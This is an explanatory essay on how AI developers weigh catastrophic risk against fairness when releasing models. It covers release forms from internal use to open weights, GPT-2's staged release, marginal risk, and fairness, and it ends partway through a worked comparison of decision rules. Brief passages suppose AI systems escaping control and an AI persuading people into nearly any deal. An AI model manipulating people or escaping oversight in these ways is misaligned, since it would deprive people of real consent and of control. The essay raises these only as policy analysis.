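# Weighing existential risk and fairness in decisions to release AI models

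## What a release decision is and what the two goals ask of it

A release decision is a choice about whether to make an AI model available and, if so, when, in what form and to whom. The company that trained the model usually makes the choice, sometimes under pressure from a government. For most software this is a commercial matter, but the most capable AI models can find and exploit flaws in software, advise on laboratory biology and work for hours without supervision. Releasing such a model can therefore endanger people who never asked for it, though withholding it also denies it to people who would have used it well.

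The two goals in a release decision are avoiding catastrophe, especially one from which humanity could not recover, and fairness (also called "equity" here). Fairness concerns how benefits and risks are divided among people, how the system treats them, and how much influence they each have over the decision.

### From internal use to open weights

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model. A release decision is mostly about who gets the file and who can only send requests to a computer that runs the model.

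Under internal use, nobody outside the company can use the model or get its weights. Under hosted access, the provider runs the model on its own computers, and users reach it through a chat application or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own data, without giving them the weights. Vetted access, which companies often call "trusted access", is hosted access for people or organisations that the provider has checked. With open weights, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers post only the weights and keep the training data and code private.

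What the developer can still do afterwards depends on the form:

| Form of release | Monitor | Change | Take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use, if the company looks | Everything | Everything |
| Vetted access | Requests from customers whose identity it has checked | Safeguards, limits, the list of customers | One customer's access, or the whole service |
| Public hosted access | Requests from each account, though not always who is behind it | Safeguards and limits, for all users at once | Accounts, or the whole service |
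| Open weights | Nothing by default | Only the copies whose holders choose to update | Nothing |

The most important step in releasing a model is letting people download it. Until then, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a developer can update filters, revoke access, watch for abuse or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot undo the publication. Download sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has already saved the file can pass it on.

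In practice, the forms of release are less distinct than in the table. Closed weights can leak, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022, 12 days after the British company Stability AI began releasing the image generator through hosted access (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). And people who can download a model's weights may lack the equipment to run them, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it.

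### How timing and partial access became policy tools

Developers began to treat the timing of a release as a safety measure in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version's weights.

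OpenAI meant to use the interval between releases to learn from each version before deciding on the next, and outsiders had time to prepare. Four research partners studied the larger versions early, some under a legal agreement and some through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, which scored 6.72 out of 10 for the third size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. As of November, OpenAI had reported no strong evidence of actual misuse.

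None of this shows that the delay prevented any harm, since other people could build similar models and did. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided against publishing it, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it was feasible. But the method remained in use. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 after a preview for "trusted partners" only. The US government had requested the limited preview so that the model's capabilities could be assessed first.

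OpenAI chose its GPT-2 partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" make such choices, partly so that auditors would not fear losing early access if they published unflattering results.

Staging governs when people get a model, while Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, considers what they get. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can offer the tool without the information. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information does not work. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could then either generate no text or find replacement code online and use the model without restriction. Structured access instead combines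 controls on who may use the model, and for what, with controls on modification, since a user who can retrain the model can remove any limits built into it.

Solaiman then ordered the options from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. Staged release fits this list poorly because it is a way of moving along the range rather than a point on it. Greater openness lets more outsiders audit and study the system but makes its risks harder for anyone to control. Closed release keeps more power with a few rich organisations. Shevlane had already addressed this objection to closed release, replying that the developer need not decide on access, since other bodies could do it or governments could regulate it.

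### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and three routes to them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths. An engineered disease that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but an existential one only if humanity never recovered. Laws and company policies mostly use the broader term, but they don't always define it the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, follows the definition of catastrophic risk in California law and warns that the company's other main safety policy may use a different one.

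A release can raise these risks in three ways. The most familiar is misuse, where someone uses the model to build a weapon or attack a power grid. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards are training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Models with open weights are the most exposed to misuse because users can remove the safeguards.

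Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Releasing a model might make this more likely, because many people would have copies and nobody could switch them all off, but the evidence is thin. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, publishes open-weight models. Withholding a model does not remove the danger either. Commey reports that OpenAI traced a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never released.

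The third route is concentration of power, and withholding a model can increase this risk. If one company or state had models far stronger than everyone else's, it might use them to entrench itself permanently. Humanity could then lose its future prospects without mass death. This route is more speculative than misuse, but it means that the most closed option is not necessarily the safest.

### Dual use, marginal risk and substitutes

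Misuse is hard to judge in advance. Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The volunteers who maintain a widely used program could use it to find and repair flaws in their code, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and break in. A capability that can serve both protection and harm is called dual-use. Hosted access does not solve the problem, because the provider may not be able to tell whether a request to look for flaws comes from a maintainer or a criminal.

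The criminal, however, already had tools such as fuzzers, which throw malformed input at a program until it crashes and have existed for decades. The relevant quantity is therefore marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that posed by tools people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to estimate it. The analyst names the threat and the attackers, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions.

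Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to automated flaw-finding in 2024 and judged the marginal risk of open weights to be low. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That judgement is now out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a model sold only to vetted organisations, reports a score of 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known flaws. The method has held up better, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of and includes no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or against the downsides of not releasing.

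An analyst may also judge open weights quite differently depending on whether the comparison is with the world as it is or with hosted access to the same model. Comparing each release with the one before can be especially misleading, since Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound. If each of ten releases made a serious attack 5% more likely than the last, every one of them might look acceptable, but the risk after the tenth would be about 63% higher than before the first.

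The baseline depends partly on substitutes, which are other routes to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy. Commey argues that whether something is a substitute depends on the person and the task. A state agency might steal the flaw-finding model or train its own on the outputs, but the volunteers probably can't do either. Another model might be as good at finding flaws but worse at carrying out a whole intrusion. Commey cites July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer that withholds such a model should expect one nearly as good to be available for download within the year, although not everybody will be able to run it.

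### Four questions about fairness

Fairness is easier to apply to a release decision as four separate questions.

The fairness of a release depends partly on who can use the model. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%, according to Bengio and colleagues. Even people with an account get less use from a model if it handles their language badly or its safeguards block their legitimate requests (a wrongful refusal).

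People who never use a model often bear the risks of its release. When someone fine-tunes an open image generator to make sexual pictures of a particular woman, the harm falls on her. Risks also spread between countries once a model's weights are out, and nobody can reverse the release, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

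The people who benefit from a model need not be the ones who use it. A patient may benefit from a model that only the hospital can afford, and everyone who runs a program benefits when its maintainers use a model to repair a flaw. People may also have access to a model and gain little from it. Tse and colleagues see an advantage in open weights because outsiders can adapt a model to languages that its developer has no commercial reason to serve.

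A release decision affects who has a say in how a model behaves. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who have a model's weights can change how it behaves. Solaiman notes that the people a model affects most rarely work at the companies that build it.

A release can do well on one question and badly on another. By November 2019 anyone with suitable hardware could use GPT-2, but OpenAI alone had decided when to release it and which researchers could see the larger versions first.

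### Release in December 2026

Developers now combine several forms of release for the same model. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on the day it announced the model and published the weights eleven days later. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that limit its performance in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted security teams and life scientists, whose data Anthropic keeps for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. The leading companies also hold back models stronger than any they sell.

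## Why avoiding catastrophe and fairness are both needed

A developer that cared only about preventing a catastrophe might never release its best model, and one that cared only about access might publish the weights on the day training ended. The argument for pursuing both goals has four premises:

1. Developers of powerful AI impose some risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Fairness entitles people who bear such a risk to a share of the gains.
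3. A catastrophe would destroy what fairness protects, including the prospects of the people who have least.
4. Leaving people out makes a catastrophe more likely.

The premise that people who bear a risk deserve a share of the gains is a moral claim, so no experiment could settle it. The premises that developers impose the risk and that exclusion raises it are empirical. A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy fairness almost by definition, but the claim that a smaller one would do so needs evidence. If all four premises are true, it follows that neither goal can be ignored, but not that the two deserve equal weight.

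### Risk without consent

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in general, is coming, and ask what good policy would then look like. They look for considerations that should count for more in that situation than they do today, whatever weight a person gives them now, and do not defend one moral theory. For example, someone who cares only a little about equality might find reason to care somewhat more.

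The best-known example from Bostrom and colleagues is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If creating superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she bears that risk like everyone else, although nobody asked her and she has no part in the project. Economists call an activity's effects on outsiders externalities, so this is a risk externality. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that, if things turn out well, fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits.

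They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for risk as well as for harm that happens. Courts usually award damages after an injury, but damages are useless if the victim is dead, the culprit cannot pay, or an extinction has left no court to award them.

Suppose a release adds a one-in-ten-million chance that everybody dies. If preventing one death is worth $1 million, each person is owed ten cents in compensation, and the total for eight billion people is $800 million. Both inputs are open to dispute. Nobody can measure the probability, and if the value of a life depends on what people can afford to pay for safety, poor people will get less than rich people for the same risk.

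Bostrom and colleagues caution that an innovator who pays for every risk to strangers, but earns nothing from the benefits to them, may have too little reason to innovate. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) names two antibiotics that researchers found with AI, halicin and abaucin, and points out that slowing AI could deprive people of benefits like these. A developer that withholds a useful model therefore also leaves people it never consulted worse off.

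The principle allows the girl's share to be money or medicine instead of the model, and a villager without a computer would probably prefer either. The principle also does not give her a say in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues treat consent as a separate matter and worry that it could become worthless, since a sufficiently persuasive AI system might talk almost anyone into almost any deal.

The premise that developers impose such a risk is better supported for catastrophic risk than for existential risk. Human-IST, a research group at the University of Fribourg, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers in *AI going rogue?* (2026) and described the literature on existential risk from AI as fragmented and full of bold claims that often lack support. That is a fair criticism of confident estimates that AI will take over, but the girl's claim does not depend on a takeover. An engineered pandemic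 would also reach her village, and several companies could not rule out biological misuse of their models.

### Sharing as insurance, and the promise of abundance

The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the future of AI puts people behind a partial veil, because nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. An extra dollar also means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Most people would therefore gain from a kind of insurance, in which whoever profits from AI shares part of the gains with everyone else.

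The same reasoning applies to power. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. So most people have reason to want guaranteed rights as well as guaranteed income.

This argument appeals to self-interest, so even a person with no interest in fairness might accept it. But insurance only makes sense before the outcome is known, and a company that is already well ahead has less to insure against than it did in 2016. The girl in Azerbaijan also never had a realistic chance of owning the winning company, so she has nothing to offer in the bargain. Rawls's veil protects her because it is imaginary and hides everybody's position. Real uncertainty about who will win supports a deal among the contenders, but extending that deal to everyone else requires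 a moral argument such as risk compensation.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that sharing could become very cheap. In their example, giving every person on Earth $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion annually at the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, several times world economic output. The cost would fall to 5% of output if the economy grew to about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings.

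Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, six doublings would take about 200 years. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that an economy run by machine minds with human-level ability could double every year or even every month.

In a very rich future, a government would need to be only a little generous to end poverty. Bostrom and colleagues call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity, and they think the most important thing in such a future is to make sure generosity never falls to zero.

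A fixed cost takes a smaller share of a larger economy. But it is an empirical question whether AI will bring that much growth and whether the people who control the wealth will care even a little about sharing it. Some goods, including political influence, also stay scarce however rich the world becomes. A company that releases a model in 2026 has no such abundance to distribute, so giving away access takes money and computing power it could use elsewhere. The abundance argument is a better reason to commit now to sharing later than to share any particular model today.

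### How each goal depends on the other

If everyone dies, there is nobody left to be treated fairly. This part of the argument needs no data, and it applies with special force to people who have had little from life so far, since they would lose their chance of ever having more. (Whether their losses should formally count for more is a matter for the decision rule.)

Smaller catastrophes are less clear-cut. Jecker and colleagues describe a standard way to break a risk down:

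risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The same disease would probably kill more people where there are few hospitals. But an attack on computer networks might do the most damage in rich countries, which depend on them most. So a developer cannot assume that every measure against catastrophe also helps the poor.

The two goals overlap more if existential risk covers more than extinction, because a regime that shut most people out of wealth and power forever could then be an existential catastrophe because of its unfairness alone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, acknowledge that philosophers use this broad definition but prefer to reserve the term for extinction, which is the focus of most of the debate about AI. Under their definition, such a regime would not count as an existential catastrophe, though it would be just as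 terrible.

Smaller harms might also add up to an existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden "decisive" disaster with an "accumulative" one, in which a series of linked disruptions gradually pushes society past critical thresholds. Jecker and colleagues give an example of how one harm can worsen another, in which conspiracy theories help infectious diseases spread and so make a global pandemic more likely. If present harms do accumulate in this way, reducing them also reduces existential risk, but whether they do depends on how they interact in practice.

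Exclusion could also raise the risk by encouraging a race. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers desperate to be first may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and do without control methods that make a model slower or more expensive. A country or company that expects to get nothing if it comes second has more reason to do this than one with a guaranteed share.

Jecker and colleagues suggest that international solidarity would help the world respond to existential threats by building trust, and that concern for people alive today might strengthen concern for later generations instead of competing with it. They offer this as a possibility, without measurements. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a blog post about their paper, they say that an ethical critique of AI would do better to start with the growing power of the technology giants. Many people who worry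 about existential risk also worry about that power. Who should make release decisions depends partly on how much AI is concentrating power.

However, exclusion can sometimes lower the risk. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access, including people who want to build a weapon. Bostrom and colleagues even consider an extreme form of exclusion, favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage over all others so that it could stabilise the world if cooperation failed.

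The claim that fairness makes the world safer is more convincing for sharing the benefits of AI than for sharing the models. But even sharing the benefits has limits, because a guaranteed income might calm a competitor that wants money but probably not one that fears being dominated.

### The case for putting survival first

Some philosophers think avoiding catastrophe matters far more than fairness. Their best-known argument is the astronomical waste argument, named after a 2003 paper by Bostrom. It starts from the idea that humanity could survive for an extremely long time and settle other parts of the universe. It also assumes that future lives matter as much as present ones, and that the right action is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Since extinction would prevent all those future lives, even a very small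 reduction in its probability would have enormous expected value.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn estimate that the stars within reach could support something like 10³⁵ human lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ if the minds were digital. The gain from making extinction less likely is then

expected lives gained = reduction in probability × number of future lives

Even with the lower estimate, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) gains 10¹⁵ lives, more than 100,000 times the number of people alive today. An essay from the research centre global dis:connect quotes Bostrom as valuing a reduction of this size at a hundred billion times a billion human lives, and observes that such arithmetic makes every attempt to help people in the near term look insignificant.

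By this reasoning, a developer could justify withholding a life-saving medical model for decades if doing so reduced the risk of extinction by an amount far too small to detect. No complaint from the people left without the model could outweigh 10¹⁵ lives.

But nobody can estimate a probability to twenty decimal places. Jecker and colleagues quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction from AI, acknowledging that there are no actuarial statistics for this danger as there are for asteroid strikes. It is also uncertain whether withholding a model would lower the risk, because it might raise it slightly by concentrating power or leaving defenders without a tool they need. With so many future lives at stake, the whole decision then depends on a guess about whether withholding the model raises or lowers the risk by a tiny amount.

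Jecker and colleagues also argue that a disaster does not wrong the people who never exist because of it. This may be right, but it does not defeat the argument for preventing such a disaster, which depends on how much good there will be rather than on whether anyone is wronged.

They are more persuasive about its moral starting point. They say that maximising total welfare without regard to relationships is a distinctively Western way of thinking, and that traditions such as the African ethic of ubuntu allow some partiality towards people alive now and may condemn sacrificing one person to help many. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom they also quote, thinks instead that neglecting the future is unfair, because it privileges a small minority of all the people who could ever live.

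*A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary on their paper, objects to letting uncertain benefits to an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive now, and adds that this conclusion often suits the billionaires who promote it. The billionaires' interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

A large risk of extinction is urgent even if we count only the eight billion people now alive. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among them, which would justify a long delay and great expense. A one-in-ten-million chance means 800 expected deaths, and releasing a model that led to a good new medicine might easily save more people than that. Counting only the living therefore lets a developer compare small extinction risks with other harms and benefits.

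Even a person who accepts the astronomical numbers has some reason to care about fairness. If sharing the benefits of AI makes a race less likely, that person should support sharing just to improve the odds of survival. But that support would depend on sharing having this effect. According to Jecker and colleagues, the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading defender of concern for the long-term future, concedes that this view would direct resources away from problems such as global poverty.

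### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Jecker and colleagues argue from the side of fairness that extinction gets more weight than it deserves because it makes headlines, and that it diverts attention from people AI is already harming. They cite research that found the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also point to people missing from the data AI systems learn from. In Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, the average household produced no digital data in 2018, while the average American household could produce a new data point every six seconds.

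Jecker and colleagues also see a conflict of interest. Many of the people who warn about extinction run or fund AI companies, and these companies profit from AI while helping to set the terms of the ethical debate. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included none from African or South American countries. But Jecker and colleagues end by asking for a wider view that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

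Their paper does not measure how much attention is diverted. Its closest evidence is a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, most of whom were concerned about immediate problems, such as a greater reliance on recognising patterns without understanding them (69%) and results that entrench bias (58%). But the poll was about AI tools in science, so it is not surprising that the scientists' concerns were about those tools.

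In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend judging particular risks separately from the politics of risk. A company might exaggerate a danger to make its product look powerful, but the danger could still be real.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into parts. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

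Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they admit there may be some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data could be a priority for people worried about present harms but look ineffective to people worried about extinction.

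One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. The reasoning is careful, but the evidence consists mostly of individual examples. The veto of a bill on catastrophic risk does not show how much time legislators would have spent on bias if they had never discussed that bill.

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short text, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York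 Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on views of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, were less consistent:

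| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
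| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many produces some striking results by chance.

Only the 0.42-point drop in the rated impact of immediate harms suggests distraction. The drop narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

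The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### Attitudes, budgets and staff

A survey cannot show whether work on existential risk takes money or staff away from work on present harms. A participant can rate extinction and discrimination equally high without giving anything up, but a company with ten safety engineers has to decide what each of them will do. An engineer building a filter against biological weapons is not testing whether the model works equally well for speakers of different dialects. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years, and the people who answer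 online surveys don't usually set budgets.

A few people can redirect a lot of money without any change that a survey of public opinion would detect. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, made AI safety a priority after what it called a "shallow investigation". This consisted of informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm.

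The money did not necessarily come from work on fairness, since Open Philanthropy might otherwise have spent it on something unrelated to AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still getting funded. This is evidence that support did not collapse, but it cannot show how much support there would have been if people had talked less about extinction.

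The claim that avoiding catastrophe and ensuring fairness compete for resources is plausible for individual organisations but unproven for the field as a whole. To test it properly, researchers would need to track grants, jobs and computing time over several years, and check whether work on present harms shrank more at organisations that suddenly became concerned about existential risk than at similar ones that did not.

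### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

There is better evidence that researchers who study the two goals seldom work together. AI safety research deals mainly with keeping capable systems reliable and under control, while AI ethics research deals mainly with discrimination, lack of accountability and other social harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched more than 100,000 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then examined who had written papers with whom.

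They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same group. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors. So the separation between the groups is real, though this difference of 4.6 percentage points is modest.

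Roytburg and Miller also call the contact between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But shuffling the labels only lowered this figure to 52.9%, which suggests that most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific authors and has little to do with the divide.

Sorting by keywords is also crude, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. Co-authorship doesn't measure whether one field takes money from the other, because two groups can work separately without competing for funds.

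In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how the papers in each field discuss the other, and they distinguish four ways of handling the divide. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other side, and in disengagement, they ignore it. In compartmentalised coexistence, they acknowledge the other side's concerns but keep a separate agenda. In critical bridging, they spell out the disagreements and look for problems to work on together.

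Researchers collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research, including papers published only on the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. Of the papers the model could read in full, 95.4% showed disengagement. Only 72 showed compartmentalised coexistence, 59 critical bridging and 32 radical confrontation. Radical confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%).

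The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scoring cannot detect refusal. A paper on making an image classifier more reliable counts as disengaged if it never discusses ethics, and most papers in any science ignore neighboring fields.

The scores are also somewhat subjective. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores.

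In the study, about 31% of the papers bridging the two fields dealt with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers. These bridging papers typically apply a technique from safety research to a question from ethics, such as whose values a model should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

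Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together more on problems that both already study, though they accept that separate lines of research can be valuable and do not ask the two communities to merge or agree on a philosophy. One shared problem is open-weight models. Ethics papers on these models concentrate on who is liable and accountable for harm, while safety papers concentrate on how people might misuse them. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to answer both questions.

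## Setting a decision rule for both goals

When one form of release is safer and another is fairer, a developer that accepts both goals has to choose between them. If it improvises each time, commercial pressure may decide close cases, and outsiders cannot tell whether it treats similar models alike. A decision rule is a method that the developer states in advance and applies to every model. The developer could add up expected gains and losses, set a limit on catastrophic risk, give priority to the worse off, or release models only on terms that everyone exposed to the risk could reasonably accept.

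### One model and three ways to release it

An invented example makes these rules easier to compare. A developer can offer a new model through vetted access, public hosted access or open weights. Each option adds a different chance of catastrophe and brings different benefits to the richer and poorer halves of the world's population:

| Option | Added chance of catastrophe | Benefit to richer half | Benefit to poorer half |
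|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
| Public hosted access | 0.3% | 20 | 10 |
| Open weights | 1% | 22 | 16 |

One unit is the same amount of wellbeing for everyone. In a catastrophe, each half would lose 1,000 units, for a total loss of 2,000. Withholding the model brings no benefit and adds no risk. This is a simplification, since withholding a model can also be dangerous.

### Adding up expected gains and losses

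The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = total benefit − added chance of catastrophe × 2,000

Vetted access scores 11 − 2 = 9, public hosted access 30 − 6 = 24, and open weights 38 − 20 = 18. The developer should therefore choose public hosted access.

Under this rule, the developer must count everyone equally and consider what people lose when it withholds a model. The rule also shows how much the answer depends on each estimate. With the other numbers unchanged, open weights are best if the loss from a catastrophe is below about 1,140 units. Public hosted access is best from there up to 9,500 units, and vetted access from 9,500 to 11,000. Above 11,000, withholding the model is best.

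A developer that counts future people will easily pass that point. If their losses make a catastrophe a hundred times worse, the scores fall to −189, −570 and −1,962, so every release is worse than none, though a factor of 5.5 would be enough. The developer could reach the same result without counting future people if it decided that all three probabilities were 5.5 times higher than it first thought. Since nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, a developer could get almost any answer it wanted by adjusting its guesses within a plausible range.

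Plain addition also does not account for who gets the benefits. If public hosted access gave 30 units to the richer half and none to the poorer half, it would still score 24.

### Setting a ceiling on catastrophic risk

A developer could instead rule out every option above some level of risk and choose the fairest of the rest. With a limit of 0.2%, only vetted access remains.

A ceiling is attractive because, under it, no amount of ordinary benefit can justify a large chance of an irreversible disaster. The developer doesn't have to assign a value to extinction or decide how much future people count. The developer also has a strong reason to improve safeguards, because cutting the risk of public hosted access to 0.15% would bring that option under the ceiling.

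Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on how carefully companies train, test and safeguard their models. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, the percentages in the example partly depend on the developer's own effort, and the developer should try to lower them before choosing among the options.

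However, a ceiling can reduce benefits by more than it reduces expected loss. Moving from public hosted access to vetted access avoids 4 units of expected loss but gives up 19 units of benefit, 9 of which would have gone to the poorer half. Under vetted access, the poorer half gains 1 unit and bears an expected loss of 1, so its expected net gain is zero.

The developer also has to define "fairest". If fairness means equality, withholding the model is fairer than vetted access, because neither half gets any benefit from a withheld model. If the risk ceiling were 1%, all three releases would be allowed. Open weights would give the poorer half the largest benefit, but public hosted access would leave it slightly better off after accounting for its share of the risk.

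Small risks add up across releases, so capping the risk of each release limits the total risk only if the number of releases is also capped. A budget for total risk would work better, but several companies would have to divide it, and each would want the largest share.

### Giving priority to the worse off

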